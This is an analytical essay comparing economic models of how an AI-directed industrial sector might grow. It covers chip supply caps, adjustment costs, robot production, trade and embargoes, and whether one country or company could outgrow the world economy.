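Binder's answer also assumes that an AI needs about as much computing as a human brain. He accepts that growth could be much slower if costs were 1,000 times higher, though he expects such costs to fall quickly. While costs were that high, replacing a dollar of yearly pay would take about $50 of data-centre capital, and employers would keep people in nearly every job.

The date of a chip shortage also determines whether it involves the outside economy. If chip supply grows 25% a year, the shortage would begin, by the previous section's estimate, when the sector is a little over half the size of the outside economy and total output has not yet doubled. Outside chip makers would still matter a great deal at that point. If the shortage began after four doublings, new production would make up about 94% of total output, and the sector would be waiting for its own chip plants.

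## How models of the whole world economy represent the change

Models of the whole world economy add almost all production together and track how much of the total goes to AI. Binder's input-output models, by contrast, divide one country into many industries and leave out the rest of the world.

AI can get more chips if the world makes more of them or if a larger share of them goes to AI. Raising the share is much quicker, but the share can't exceed 100%. Once the share stops rising, AI can expand only as fast as chip production does.

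### Caps on AI's share

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) gives a median estimate of about three years between AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it.

In the model, AI's abilities depend on the largest training run, meaning the computation that goes into creating a single AI system. A developer can enlarge that run with better software, better chips or more chips. For the number of chips,

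growth of chips in the run = growth of the world's chips + growth of the run's share

Models of the whole world economy combine everyone's output into a single total, with no outside economy, and part of that total pays for the next period's machines and chips. In *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the labour force and general productivity grow at rates the modeller chooses in advance.

Davidson expects companies and governments to "wake up" to AI's value roughly when it could automate 6% of tasks. The largest training run's share of the world's chips then triples every year until it reaches a cap, while the world's stock of chips grows about 25% a year. The table starts with a share of 0.1% and caps it at 10%.

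| Year | World's chips | Share in the largest run | Chips in the run | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 125 | 0.3% | 0.4 | 3.75 times |
| 2 | 156 | 0.9% | 1.4 | 3.75 times |
| 3 | 195 | 2.7% | 5.3 | 3.75 times |
| 4 | 244 | 8.1% | 20 | 3.75 times |
| 5 | 305 | 10% | 31 | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 381 | 10% | 38 | 1.25 times |

The slowdown is abrupt, even though nothing has changed at the chip factories. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* uses a slower rate in its overall calculation, with the share roughly doubling each year. At that rate, and counting better chips and software, the effective size of the largest run grows about fivefold a year until the share reaches its cap, and 2.5-fold a year afterwards.

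The 10% cap represents a training run that uses 30% of the world's chips for four months. A second cap limits world spending on chips to 10% of world output. Davidson starts from the 60% of output that goes to wages and lowers the figure because AI systems have other running costs and may earn less than people do. Together the caps limit one training run to 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year today. Hardware research has a separate cap of 1% of world output in the summary and 3% in the full report.

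None of these numbers is based on an estimate of how much suppliers could spare or what they would charge. But changing them moves the date of the slowdown only slightly. Raising the cap in the table from 10% to 30% would allow one more year of tripling. The number of chips would change more, since the run would then be about five years ahead of where it would have been under the lower cap.

The 25% growth in chips does reflect a limit on supply. Davidson based it on the growth of TSMC, the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory, and the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War. He describes such figures as wild guesses, but this one falls within the range of current forecasts for 2027, which put growth in the relevant kinds of chips at 20 to 27%.

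The larger omission is the effect of demand on prices. The *Takeoff speeds report* sets aside the possibility that demand makes chips of a given quality more expensive, and in effect treats dollars spent as chips bought. That would be a serious error in 2026, when, by the earlier estimate, AI data centres are buying about $570 billion of chips that would have cost $400 billion at 2025 prices. Counting dollars would overstate the quantity of chips by more than 40%.

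Including prices would make the slowdown gradual. The next table shows what happens when AI's chip budget triples, using the short-run elasticities from the machine example (0.2 for supply and 0.3 for other buyers' demand).

| AI's share of chips beforehand | New price, if the old one was 1 | Increase in chips AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 2.9 times |
| 10% | 1.32 | 2.3 times |
| 40% | 1.88 | 1.6 times |
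| 80% | 2.33 | 1.3 times |

If a buyer with 1% of the chip market triples its spending, it gets almost three times as many chips. If a buyer with 40% does the same, most of the extra money goes into higher prices, even though others still buy more than half of the chips.

AI may already have used up much of its room to grow quickly by taking a larger share of chip production. Gartner expects AI data centres to account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026, so their share cannot triple again. The largest single training run uses a much smaller share and has more room to grow. Davidson's report describes how one company might buy most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and make its next run 100 times larger. It adds that scaling up sooner would prevent such a jump, because runs would already be using more of the available chips.

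Growth after the cap can exceed 25%, because world output rises as AI takes over more tasks and can pay for more chips. Two years before full automation, world output doubles every 2.4 years in the median results. One year before, it doubles every 0.7 years. Davidson thinks these rates are too fast because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

Until automation is complete, people still do some tasks that AI cannot. By the 1 / (1 − X) argument described earlier, automating half of all tasks could at most double output. Davidson's central estimate allows up to another fourfold increase, because plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human work. After that, more AI would add nothing until it could do more tasks.

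Even if AI were unlimited and automated every cognitive task, output in the model would rise only about sixfold unless the world also built more physical capital. The model treats all capital as one kind, so it cannot represent a shortage of machine tools when houses are plentiful.

### Costs that rise with speed

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, makes fast expansion expensive instead of capping it. A single planner divides world output among consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and other capital such as factories. The planner maximises the total benefit people get from consumption over time, giving later benefits less weight.

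Output is a single general good, which people can consume or the planner can turn into chips or factories. A shortage of buyers is therefore impossible. The single good also leaves out the problem that some real output, such as haircuts, cannot be turned into machine tools. The only obstacle to a rapid shift is an adjustment cost.

Let x be the chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, multiplied by an adjustment time in years. A dollar's worth of added chips then costs

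((1 + x)^χ − 1) / (χx)

where χ determines how steeply the cost rises. Epoch AI considers values above 2, because chip factories usually take 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production and depend on specialised equipment. For other capital, the cost is 1 + x/2. The table uses illustrative values, with χ at 3 and an adjustment time of one year for both.

| Yearly addition, relative to the existing stock | Cost of $1 of chips | Cost of $1 of other capital |
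|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.10 | $1.05 |
| 50% | $1.58 | $1.25 |
| 100% | $2.33 | $1.50 |
| 300% | $7.00 | $2.50 |

Suppose the world's AI chips are worth 1% of yearly world output and the planner doubles the stock every year. If output grows 3% a year, chip prices stay constant and old chips keep working, the planner spends 2.3% of output on chips in the first year. That share rises to 4.5% in the second year, 17% in the fourth and 64% in the sixth, and it would exceed 100% in the seventh.

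The planner would slow down long before that to protect consumption. The model therefore has something like Davidson's cap, but the level of the cap depends on how people value consumption now relative to later. Chips also lose about 30% of their capacity a year to wear and obsolescence, so replacing what a large stock loses takes up part of the budget before the stock can grow.

The adjustment cost in *GATE* depends on the growth rate of the stock, regardless of the stock's size relative to the economy. If the stock of AI chips doubles in a year, the planner pays the same percentage penalty whether the chips are worth 0.1% of output or 50%. The model therefore has no period in which the sector is small in the economist's sense.

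The formula fits chips fairly well, because the chip industry's capacity roughly reflects its recent sales, so doubling the world's chip stock would strain the industry whatever its size. It fits other capital less well. A young AI-directed sector could buy steel or lorries from industries much larger than itself, so the penalty should start near zero and rise as the sector's share of those markets grows.

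In *GATE*, AI speeds growth as its share rises, because it turns labour into something the economy can accumulate. Once AI can do every task, the planner can increase chips and machines together, and output grows almost in proportion. But the supply of land and natural resources is fixed, which slows growth. If they received 10% of income, doubling everything else would raise output by 87%.

A limit on heat also caps computing's energy use at about 1% of the solar energy Earth receives, and it would apply even if no outside economy were left.

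The planner can spend the whole world's income, so it never runs short of outside money. Two optional settings reduce how much it invests. Epoch AI lets users lower the apparent benefit of hardware research, since private companies capture only part of their research's value to society. Users can also make the planner unsure how much computing full automation requires. Neither setting represents lenders who demand higher interest as borrowing grows.

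### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Rose Hadshar later applied similar reasoning to physical production in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion. They describe three successive stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories, and very small machines that build things at the scale of atoms.

The first stage raises physical output about tenfold, from three gains that multiply together.

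| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Individual workers perform like the best | About 2 times |
| Firms run as well as the best firms | About 3 times |
| Office workers move to physical work | About 2 times |

Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let AI watch what they do and advise them. AI would also use the recordings to improve factories and coordinate large projects. The gain comes entirely from people, factories and firms that already exist, so in this stage the sector grows by taking over parts of the outside economy.

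The AI-directed sector could become large very quickly. If AI directs firms that employ 1% of the world's workers and raises their output tenfold, while everyone else produces as before, the sector's share of world output at constant prices is 9%. If AI directs 10% of workers, the share is 53%. The sector would reach AI 2027's threshold before it had a robot workforce, if mines and mills could supply those firms with ten times the materials.

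That condition is hard to meet, because the supply of materials doesn't increase when workers become more skilful. If AI directed the mines and mills too, they would still need more equipment. Under the earlier Cobb-Douglas assumption, twice as many workers, each twice as effective, would produce 2.5 times as much with the same equipment, not four times. With the threefold gain from better management, output would rise 7.6-fold instead of 12-fold.

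The threefold gain may also be too high. Forethought derives it from differences between existing firms, and some firms do better because they have newer equipment or a good location. Forethought makes some allowance for equipment, and notes that regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect the pace.

In the second stage, the number of robots doubles about once a year. Forethought's main calculation starts with American manufacturing, which uses about $2.10 of buildings and equipment for each dollar of value it adds in a year. If factories made only more factories, they would take about two years to reproduce themselves. They might take a year or less if they ran day and night and were better managed.

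A second calculation in the same appendix contains a crossover. A $100,000 humanoid robot that worked day and night, and was as good at the work as a very productive person, would do work worth about $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 figure is for a maker that can use an existing factory and spread the cost of the building over many years.

Once robot makers had taken over all the suitable factories, they would need to build more. If they had been spreading the cost of a factory over ten years, doubling in one year would make that part of the cost ten times as high. Building so fast would also add other costs. Forethought therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time from five months to one or two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would do the planning cheaply.

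In effect, the sector doubles every five months while it is small and every year or two once it has outgrown existing industry. The note doesn't specify at what share growth slows. It predicts that robots will be cheaper to make by then, which would lessen the slowdown.

The outside economy plays no part in the third stage. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and Forethought treats days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for machines. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth and each ran on 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them, or about 12,000 per person. No present-day supplier or customer would matter much at that scale, but the sector would have to get through the first two stages to reach it.

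### Converting car factories

Forethought cites an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd, who suggests that in under five years converted car factories might be able to make a billion humanoid robots a year. The estimate is based on weight. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year, and if each weighs 1.5 tonnes, together they weigh as much as about 1.35 billion 100-kilogram robots.

Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years would require a tenfold increase every year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, compared this with American aircraft production in the Second World War. By his rough reading, combat aircraft output grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then slowed to about a doubling each year. Todd agreed that wartime industry had not quite managed a tenfold increase every year.

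The wartime pattern resembles Davidson's cap. Output rises very fast while companies convert existing plants, then more slowly when they have to build new ones. If robot production grew tenfold for two years and then doubled annually, it would take about 12 years to reach a billion. Kokotajlo guessed that it would take only about one year with superintelligent AI directing the work, while Todd thought a fivefold speed-up over the human-only case was plausible.

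Todd's estimate depends heavily on outside inputs. He mentioned a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. A tenfold increase would take about ten years if lithium output grew 25% a year. A car plant's presses and assembly lines are also a poor guide to how many motors, joints and sensors suppliers could make. Todd accepted that the robots' extra complexity might halve the number built.

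Car prices would rise sharply long before every car plant was converted to making robots. Todd answered that half the plants could still make half a billion robots a year. He expected robot makers to earn margins of 90 to 99% at first, which would let them outbid carmakers for factories and parts.

Those margins would probably remain even if supply increased greatly. If each robot lasts three years and does the work of four people, as in Binder's model, making a billion robots a year would eventually add the equivalent of 12 billion workers to today's 3.6 billion. Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption, and with no extra equipment for them to use, the price of labour would fall by about 39%. Robot makers would still have buyers, so a shortage of lithium or motors seems a more likely obstacle.

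### Special economic zones in AI 2027

The special economic zones in AI 2027 are the clearest example of a sector that grows alongside an outside economy and trades with it. In the scenario, this trade speeds up the zones' growth until they match the human economy in size.

It gives no equations, but one can calculate how much the outside economy would have to contribute. Suppose outside help shortened the zones' doubling time from a year to nine months. Their continuous growth rate would rise from 0.69 to 0.92 a year, so outsiders would have to add a third as much as the zones added to themselves. By the time the zones' net output equalled outside output, that contribution would take 33% of outside output.

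Outsiders could probably spare no more than 13%, the upper limit on seed investment, so the nine-month doublings would end when the zones were about 39% as large as the outside economy. When the two were equal in size, even the maximum outside investment would shorten the doubling time only to about 10.6 months.

Even this assumes that outsiders ask for nothing in return in the meantime. If the zones paid for their inputs, trade would help only to the extent that buying inputs was cheaper than making them. AI 2027 is probably right that outside help matters less once the zones are as large as the human economy, but most of that decline would come before they reached that size.

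### The models compared

The table includes the models from earlier sections. "Hidden" means that a parameter stands in for the change but does not specify the size at which it happens.

| Model | Outside inputs | Buyers | Funds | Prices | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | None; one world total | Not modelled | Rise by assumption up to caps | No bidding up of chip prices | Hidden in the caps |
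| *GATE* | None; one general good | One typical household | All world output | None; faster expansion costs more | Hidden in the adjustment costs |
| Forethought's three stages | Existing workers and factories at first | Not modelled | Not modelled | Today's robot price, then a correction for new factories | Present, at no stated share |
| Todd's car factories | Car plants, parts and lithium | Plentiful by assumption | High profits | High margins at first | Hidden in the speed of conversion |
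| AI 2027's zones | Bought from the human economy | Some consumers | Investors | Not stated | Present, at equal size |
| Binder's seed-investment model | Unlimited, within the investment budget | Not needed | Fixed share of outside output | Fixed | Present for funds, absent for inputs |
| Binder's maximum-growth model | None | Not needed | Its own output | None | Assumed away |
| Binder's transition model | Existing industries; fixed foreign trade | Households receive today's consumption | Saving, up to a limit | None | Hidden in each industry's starting capacity |
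| Acemoglu and Ventura's trade model | Imported components | Foreigners, with limited demand | Export earnings | Export prices fall as output grows | Gradual, through the terms of trade |

Binder's maximum-growth model goes furthest in excluding the change by assumption. Any increase added to its growth rate to account for cheap imports no longer applies once the sector has outgrown its suppliers.

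A model can still give a reasonable date for the crossover when the crossover is hidden in its assumptions. Davidson's caps and *GATE*'s adjustment costs both prevent a buildout from tripling indefinitely, and a moderate error in a cap shifts the slowdown by only a year or so. But a user cannot learn from either model whether the sector becomes too large at 5% of world output or at 50%, because the answer depends on a number the modeller chose before running the model.

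AI 2027 and the seed-investment model keep the sector separate from the outside economy, so they can show when one outgrows the other. Both leave out the prices that would show the strain as this happens. Acemoglu and Ventura include prices, but only for countries that stay tiny relative to the world economy.

None of the models in the table follows a sector from a negligible share to a dominant one while the prices of its inputs, products and borrowing all respond. A model that did this would need at least two regions and several industries, including machine makers and chip makers whose capacity takes years to expand. The simplest improvement to Davidson's model would be to let the price of chips rise with AI's share of chips, as in the budget example above. The cap would then come from estimates of elasticity, which recent chip prices can help measure.

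## Whether a sector can outgrow the economy it trades with

A sector that doubles every year will eventually outgrow an outside economy that keeps growing at 3% a year, whatever the sector's starting size, provided it learns to make what it can no longer buy. The outcome is less certain if outsiders adopt the same technology or refuse to trade. Davidson, who built the takeoff model, also wrote Forethought's note on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He considers only economics, not military action, and his conclusions are tentative.

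### Why the largest economy pulls ahead

When two economies both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson expects full automation to change this, because an economy that could build its own workers would grow faster as it got larger. He represents this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k measures how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Output in the formula becomes infinite after 1/(kY₀) years, though a real economy would run into physical limits first.

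Suppose two economies follow the same accelerating path and one starts out 50% larger. At today's 3% growth, the smaller economy is about 14 years behind, and it stays 14 years behind as both speed up. Once both economies double every two years, the 14-year gap equals seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

### How trade moves the threshold to half

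The formula makes each economy's growth depend only on its own output, as if it bought nothing abroad. Davidson treats economies that trade freely as one economy, whose growth depends on their combined output. He also expects them to split the gains so that their shares stay the same.

If a leader produces 60 units a year, the rest of the world produces 40, and k is 0.005, then without trade the leader initially grows at 30% a year and the rest of the world at 20%. With trade, both initially grow at 50%.

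| Year | Leader, no trade | Rest, no trade | Leader's share, no trade | Leader, with trade | Rest, with trade | Leader's share, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 86 | 50 | 63% | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 1.8 | 130 | 63 | 68% | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% | – | – | – |

With trade, the leader grows tenfold in 1.8 years. Without it, the same growth takes three years, but the leader ends up with 86% of world output instead of 60%. The leader can therefore threaten to stop trading, which may get it terms that let its share rise.

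A country with less than half of world output has no such threat to make. If the United States, with about 25% of world output, stopped trading while everyone else continued, it would initially grow at 12.5% a year while the others grew at 37.5%. Its share would fall to 10% within two years.

AI 2027 also sets its threshold at half, but as the size at which trade stops adding much to growth. Davidson's threshold is the size above which an economy could give up trade and still outgrow rivals that have the same technology. He assumes that the rivals trade with one another. If they split into two blocs that don't trade with each other, with 30% each, a leader with 40% could outgrow both.

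Davidson thinks the leading AI country could plausibly pass half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and a similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would take the United States from a quarter to about 70%. The comparison is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a tiny share. Davidson's alternative, a bloc of the United States and its allies, is better supported because together they already produce more than half of world output.

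Giving up trade would also reduce output immediately, because no country can make everything it needs. Davidson supposes that every economy's output might fall to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share and could still pull ahead. He thinks the loss might be brief, and that separating gradually would avoid most of it.

Recovery time depends on how fast the economy is already growing. In the example, a leader cut from 60 units to 20 would need 6.7 years to get back to 60. An economy that had been doubling every week would recover in about three weeks.

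The losses might also be unequal. If the leader's output fell to a third of its previous level and everyone else's fell to two-thirds, the leader would need to have started with more than two-thirds of world output to still produce more than everyone else combined. An AI-directed sector that still bought its chips abroad could easily lose a larger share of its output than everyone else.

### Kokotajlo's case for a small leader

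Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could outgrow the world in this way, but thought a much smaller country, and perhaps even a company, could too. It would need a head start in AI of years, or possibly only months, and other countries would have to refrain from attacking or blockading it.

In his example, Israel is six months ahead of everyone else in developing AI far more capable than people. It could sell software, medicines, films and consulting to the world, and spend the income on minerals and other materials. It would use these to build robots and factories that could eventually reproduce without outside help. Israel would keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell only inferior versions. Once its industry was larger than everyone else's combined, it would no longer need the income from exports.

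In Davidson's example, trade speeds up both sides equally, but Kokotajlo's leader sells things people consume and buys things that help it grow, so trade builds up its industry much more than its customers'. Suppose outsiders pay with machines and materials worth 5% of their output each year. By the seed-investment formula, the leader's net output matches theirs after about 4.4 doublings. That takes 4.4 years if its factories double annually and 4.4 months if they double monthly.

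Sales on that scale would be roughly $6 trillion a year, about 45 times the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Software could perhaps spread that quickly, but new medicines normally need years of trials before anyone can sell them. A leader with only six months would probably have to rely on software and services, or on investors.

In Davidson's formula, a technical lead can make up for smaller size. If the leader's k is r times everyone else's, the leader can outgrow them without trade once it has more than 1/(1 + r) of world output. An economy with 5% of world output would need a k more than 19 times its rivals'. But if the rivals obtain the same technology before the leader passes half of world output, the leader will again need more than half to outgrow them.

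The next table shows how quickly a leader's output would have to double to reach half of world output before its lead ran out. It leaves out the small amount of growth elsewhere in that time.

| Starting share of world output | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Every 0.8 months | Every 1.6 months | Every 3.1 months |
| 5% | Every 1.4 months | Every 2.8 months | Every 5.7 months |
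| 25% | Every 3.8 months | Every 7.6 months | Every 15 months |

If output doubles yearly, as most estimates suggest, only the economy that starts with a quarter of world output and a two-year lead outgrows the economy it trades with. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI could soon design factories that reproduce in weeks. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI systems develop molecule-sized machines within about three months at more than 5% but less than half. Davidson accepted that figure but doubted that industry would double in under three months so early.

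Davidson considered a company that buys $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. It would have to double its capital about once a month. He later suggested that a six-month lead and $250 billion were more realistic, which would require doubling every 17 days on average. He would still bet against the company overtaking the rest of the world, though he came to think it more plausible than he had at first.

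### How fast others could copy the technology

Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is that technology spreads, as it did during catch-up growth. Customers can take robots apart to learn how they work. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing power, helped others build similar systems.

Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to spread the technology themselves. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by directing German workers in German plants. The first advanced robots might then come from Germany, and those robots would build more robots there. The American government could stop this only by blocking sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson therefore thinks the leader could outgrow the world only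 with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. In this effort, the United States and its allies would most likely extend their existing export controls on AI chips.

Copying has been fast in some historical cases and slow in others. In 1800 Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about one twenty-fifth, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). Published knowledge can take a very long time to reach a poor country. But Germany, with skilled engineers and modern factories, is much better placed to copy a machine.

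Kokotajlo objects that if AI makes one country's research 100 times faster, human engineers abroad will still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it. By then the product will be obsolete. He also expects leaks to become rarer once AI systems do the sensitive work, because fewer people will know anything worth stealing.

Davidson replied that foreign engineers would have AI too. But he conceded that a six-month lead during a rapid burst of AI progress could be worth about 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. A follower with six-month-old AI might then copy too slowly to keep up. Davidson expects the burst to end and other countries to get equally good AI, which would give them time to catch up if the industrial buildout still had years left. Kokotajlo expects the burst and the buildout to overlap, so that the leader's industry is already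 dominant by the time its rivals have comparable AI.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could gain the ability to take over the world even if AI progress was gradual. He later found a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. If a company has 30 secret ideas and its rivals gain ten new ones a year, it is three years ahead. If the rivals start gaining 100 a year, its 30-idea lead lasts less than four months.

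In Davidson's formula, the smaller economy stays 14 years behind because each economy makes all its own progress. When most progress is public, the leader has to produce far more secret ideas to keep its lead. Kokotajlo still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research would, but was unsure whether the difference would be enough to preserve a lead.

Copying can also be too slow to close a gap, even if it never stops. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two blocs, one of which starts with better AI and uses it more widely. Both leads fade as the follower catches up, but wider use generates experience that improves the leader's AI, and better AI encourages wider use.

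Let a and b be the rates at which the leads in quality and use would fade on their own, and let β and ρ be the strengths of the two feedbacks. If computing hardware is plentiful, the gap grows when

βρ > ab

If each lead would fade at 20% a year without the feedbacks, ab is 0.04. The gap closes when each feedback is 0.1, because their product, 0.01, is less than ab. Raising each feedback to 0.3 makes the product 0.09, so the gap widens.

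Nobody has measured these feedbacks for such advanced AI, and Sytsma tries values from zero to one, treating every value as equally likely. If leads fade at 20%, the gap grows in about 83% of the possible combinations. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for estimating how likely dominance is.

If foreign suppliers adopt AI and also double their output every year, a national AI-directed sector can keep buying from them for much longer, because the share of their output it buys stays constant. But their factories are then AI-directed too, so the worldwide AI-directed sector is larger and has fewer suppliers outside it.

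### What suppliers and tax authorities could demand

Davidson also doubted that a leader could keep most of the gains, because it would need help from existing companies. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the next AI developer. TSMC and many other companies in the chip supply chain are also hard to replace.

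A rough calculation shows how much such a supplier might demand. If a sector doubles every year and building a substitute would delay it by six months, it would be 29% smaller at any later date than it would have been without the delay, so it would gain by giving the supplier any stake below 29% in return for immediate help. If the sector doubled every month, the same delay would make it 98% smaller. Faster growth therefore gives a hard-to-replace supplier more bargaining power, as long as the supplier can afford to wait.

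Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around ASML by stealing its designs, buying the company, hiring its staff or paying its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson answered that much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection. ASML also built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a very capable newcomer would need months to reproduce them.

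ASML has a weaker bargaining position if no second AI developer is going to catch up with the leader. A leader that could delay its rivals for years, for example by sabotage, would leave ASML with no other buyer offering better terms. Davidson considered this Kokotajlo's strongest point.

Who wins this bargaining affects ownership more than growth. If ASML accepts a stake and expands production, the sector gets its machines sooner and can grow larger before supply limits it. If negotiations fail, the sector may run short of machines while it is still tiny.

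Foreign governments could claim a share as well. A robot factory in Germany adds to Germany's output, whoever owns it, and Germany can tax it. If taxes took a quarter of what a sector would otherwise reinvest, its doubling time would lengthen from a year to 16 months. It would then take almost 11 years instead of eight to grow from 0.5% to half of world output. The delay would be smaller if governments spent the revenue on more automated factories.

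Kokotajlo accepted that governments could collect the tax, but questioned what the money would buy if the leader refused to sell its best technology. He compared the factories to the mines, plantations and railways that European colonisers built in Africa and Asia, which local people did not control even though they stood on local land. Davidson found the comparison chilling. It applies best where host governments are too weak to seize or close the factories, unlike Germany's government today.

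### If governments end trade before markets do

An embargo can stop a sector from buying inputs, whatever the sector's size. Under the earlier outside-input formula, a sector that must buy inputs worth 10% of its output can grow to about 57% of world output before the supply of those inputs limits it. But a government that controls one of those inputs could cut off the supply when the sector produces only 1% of world output.

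Stockpiles would not help for long. If a sector has a year's supply of a material at its present rate of use and keeps doubling annually, the stockpile runs out in about nine months.

A partial embargo would make a sector reach its limit sooner. Suppose there is enough of an input for the sector to grow as large as the outside economy, and countries that make 80% of that supply stop selling. The limit then falls to a fifth of the outside economy's size, or 17% of world output. A sector that doubles every year would reach it about 2.4 years sooner, unless the remaining suppliers expanded or smugglers made up the shortfall.

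Governments that wanted to restrain a sector would have reason to act early. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower gains much more from intervening while the gap is small. Early action also works better against a lead built on deployment and investment than against one in which AI is already speeding up its own improvement. But a sector with 0.5% of world output may seem too small to justify an embargo, even though it could pass 5% in three and a half years.

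The sector's own government could also intervene. Davidson expects a company trying to outgrow the world to meet resistance at home, since its industrial power could become military power. It would have to lobby hard to keep permission to build. A state that controlled its industry directly would face less resistance. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the industrial race.

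Countries that joined an embargo would give up growth. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes how countries that delay joining the expansion risk facing rivals 10, 100 and then 1,000 times their size. A country that stayed out for three years would be an eighth the size of a rival that started level with it and doubled every year. Each country would therefore be tempted to sell to the sector before others did, even if they would all be safer if none sold.

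The leading bloc would have a similar problem holding together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom exclude the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could exclude the other 25, and people who foresee this might refuse to join. He thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could keep a bloc together, and that a government could prevent such splits within a single country.

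Countries can also keep some power after losing their economic weight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dominating it. Davidson replied that a very large technological lead might eventually remove that protection. Until it did, a nuclear-armed country could refuse to supply the sector without much fear that the sector's owners would seize what they needed.
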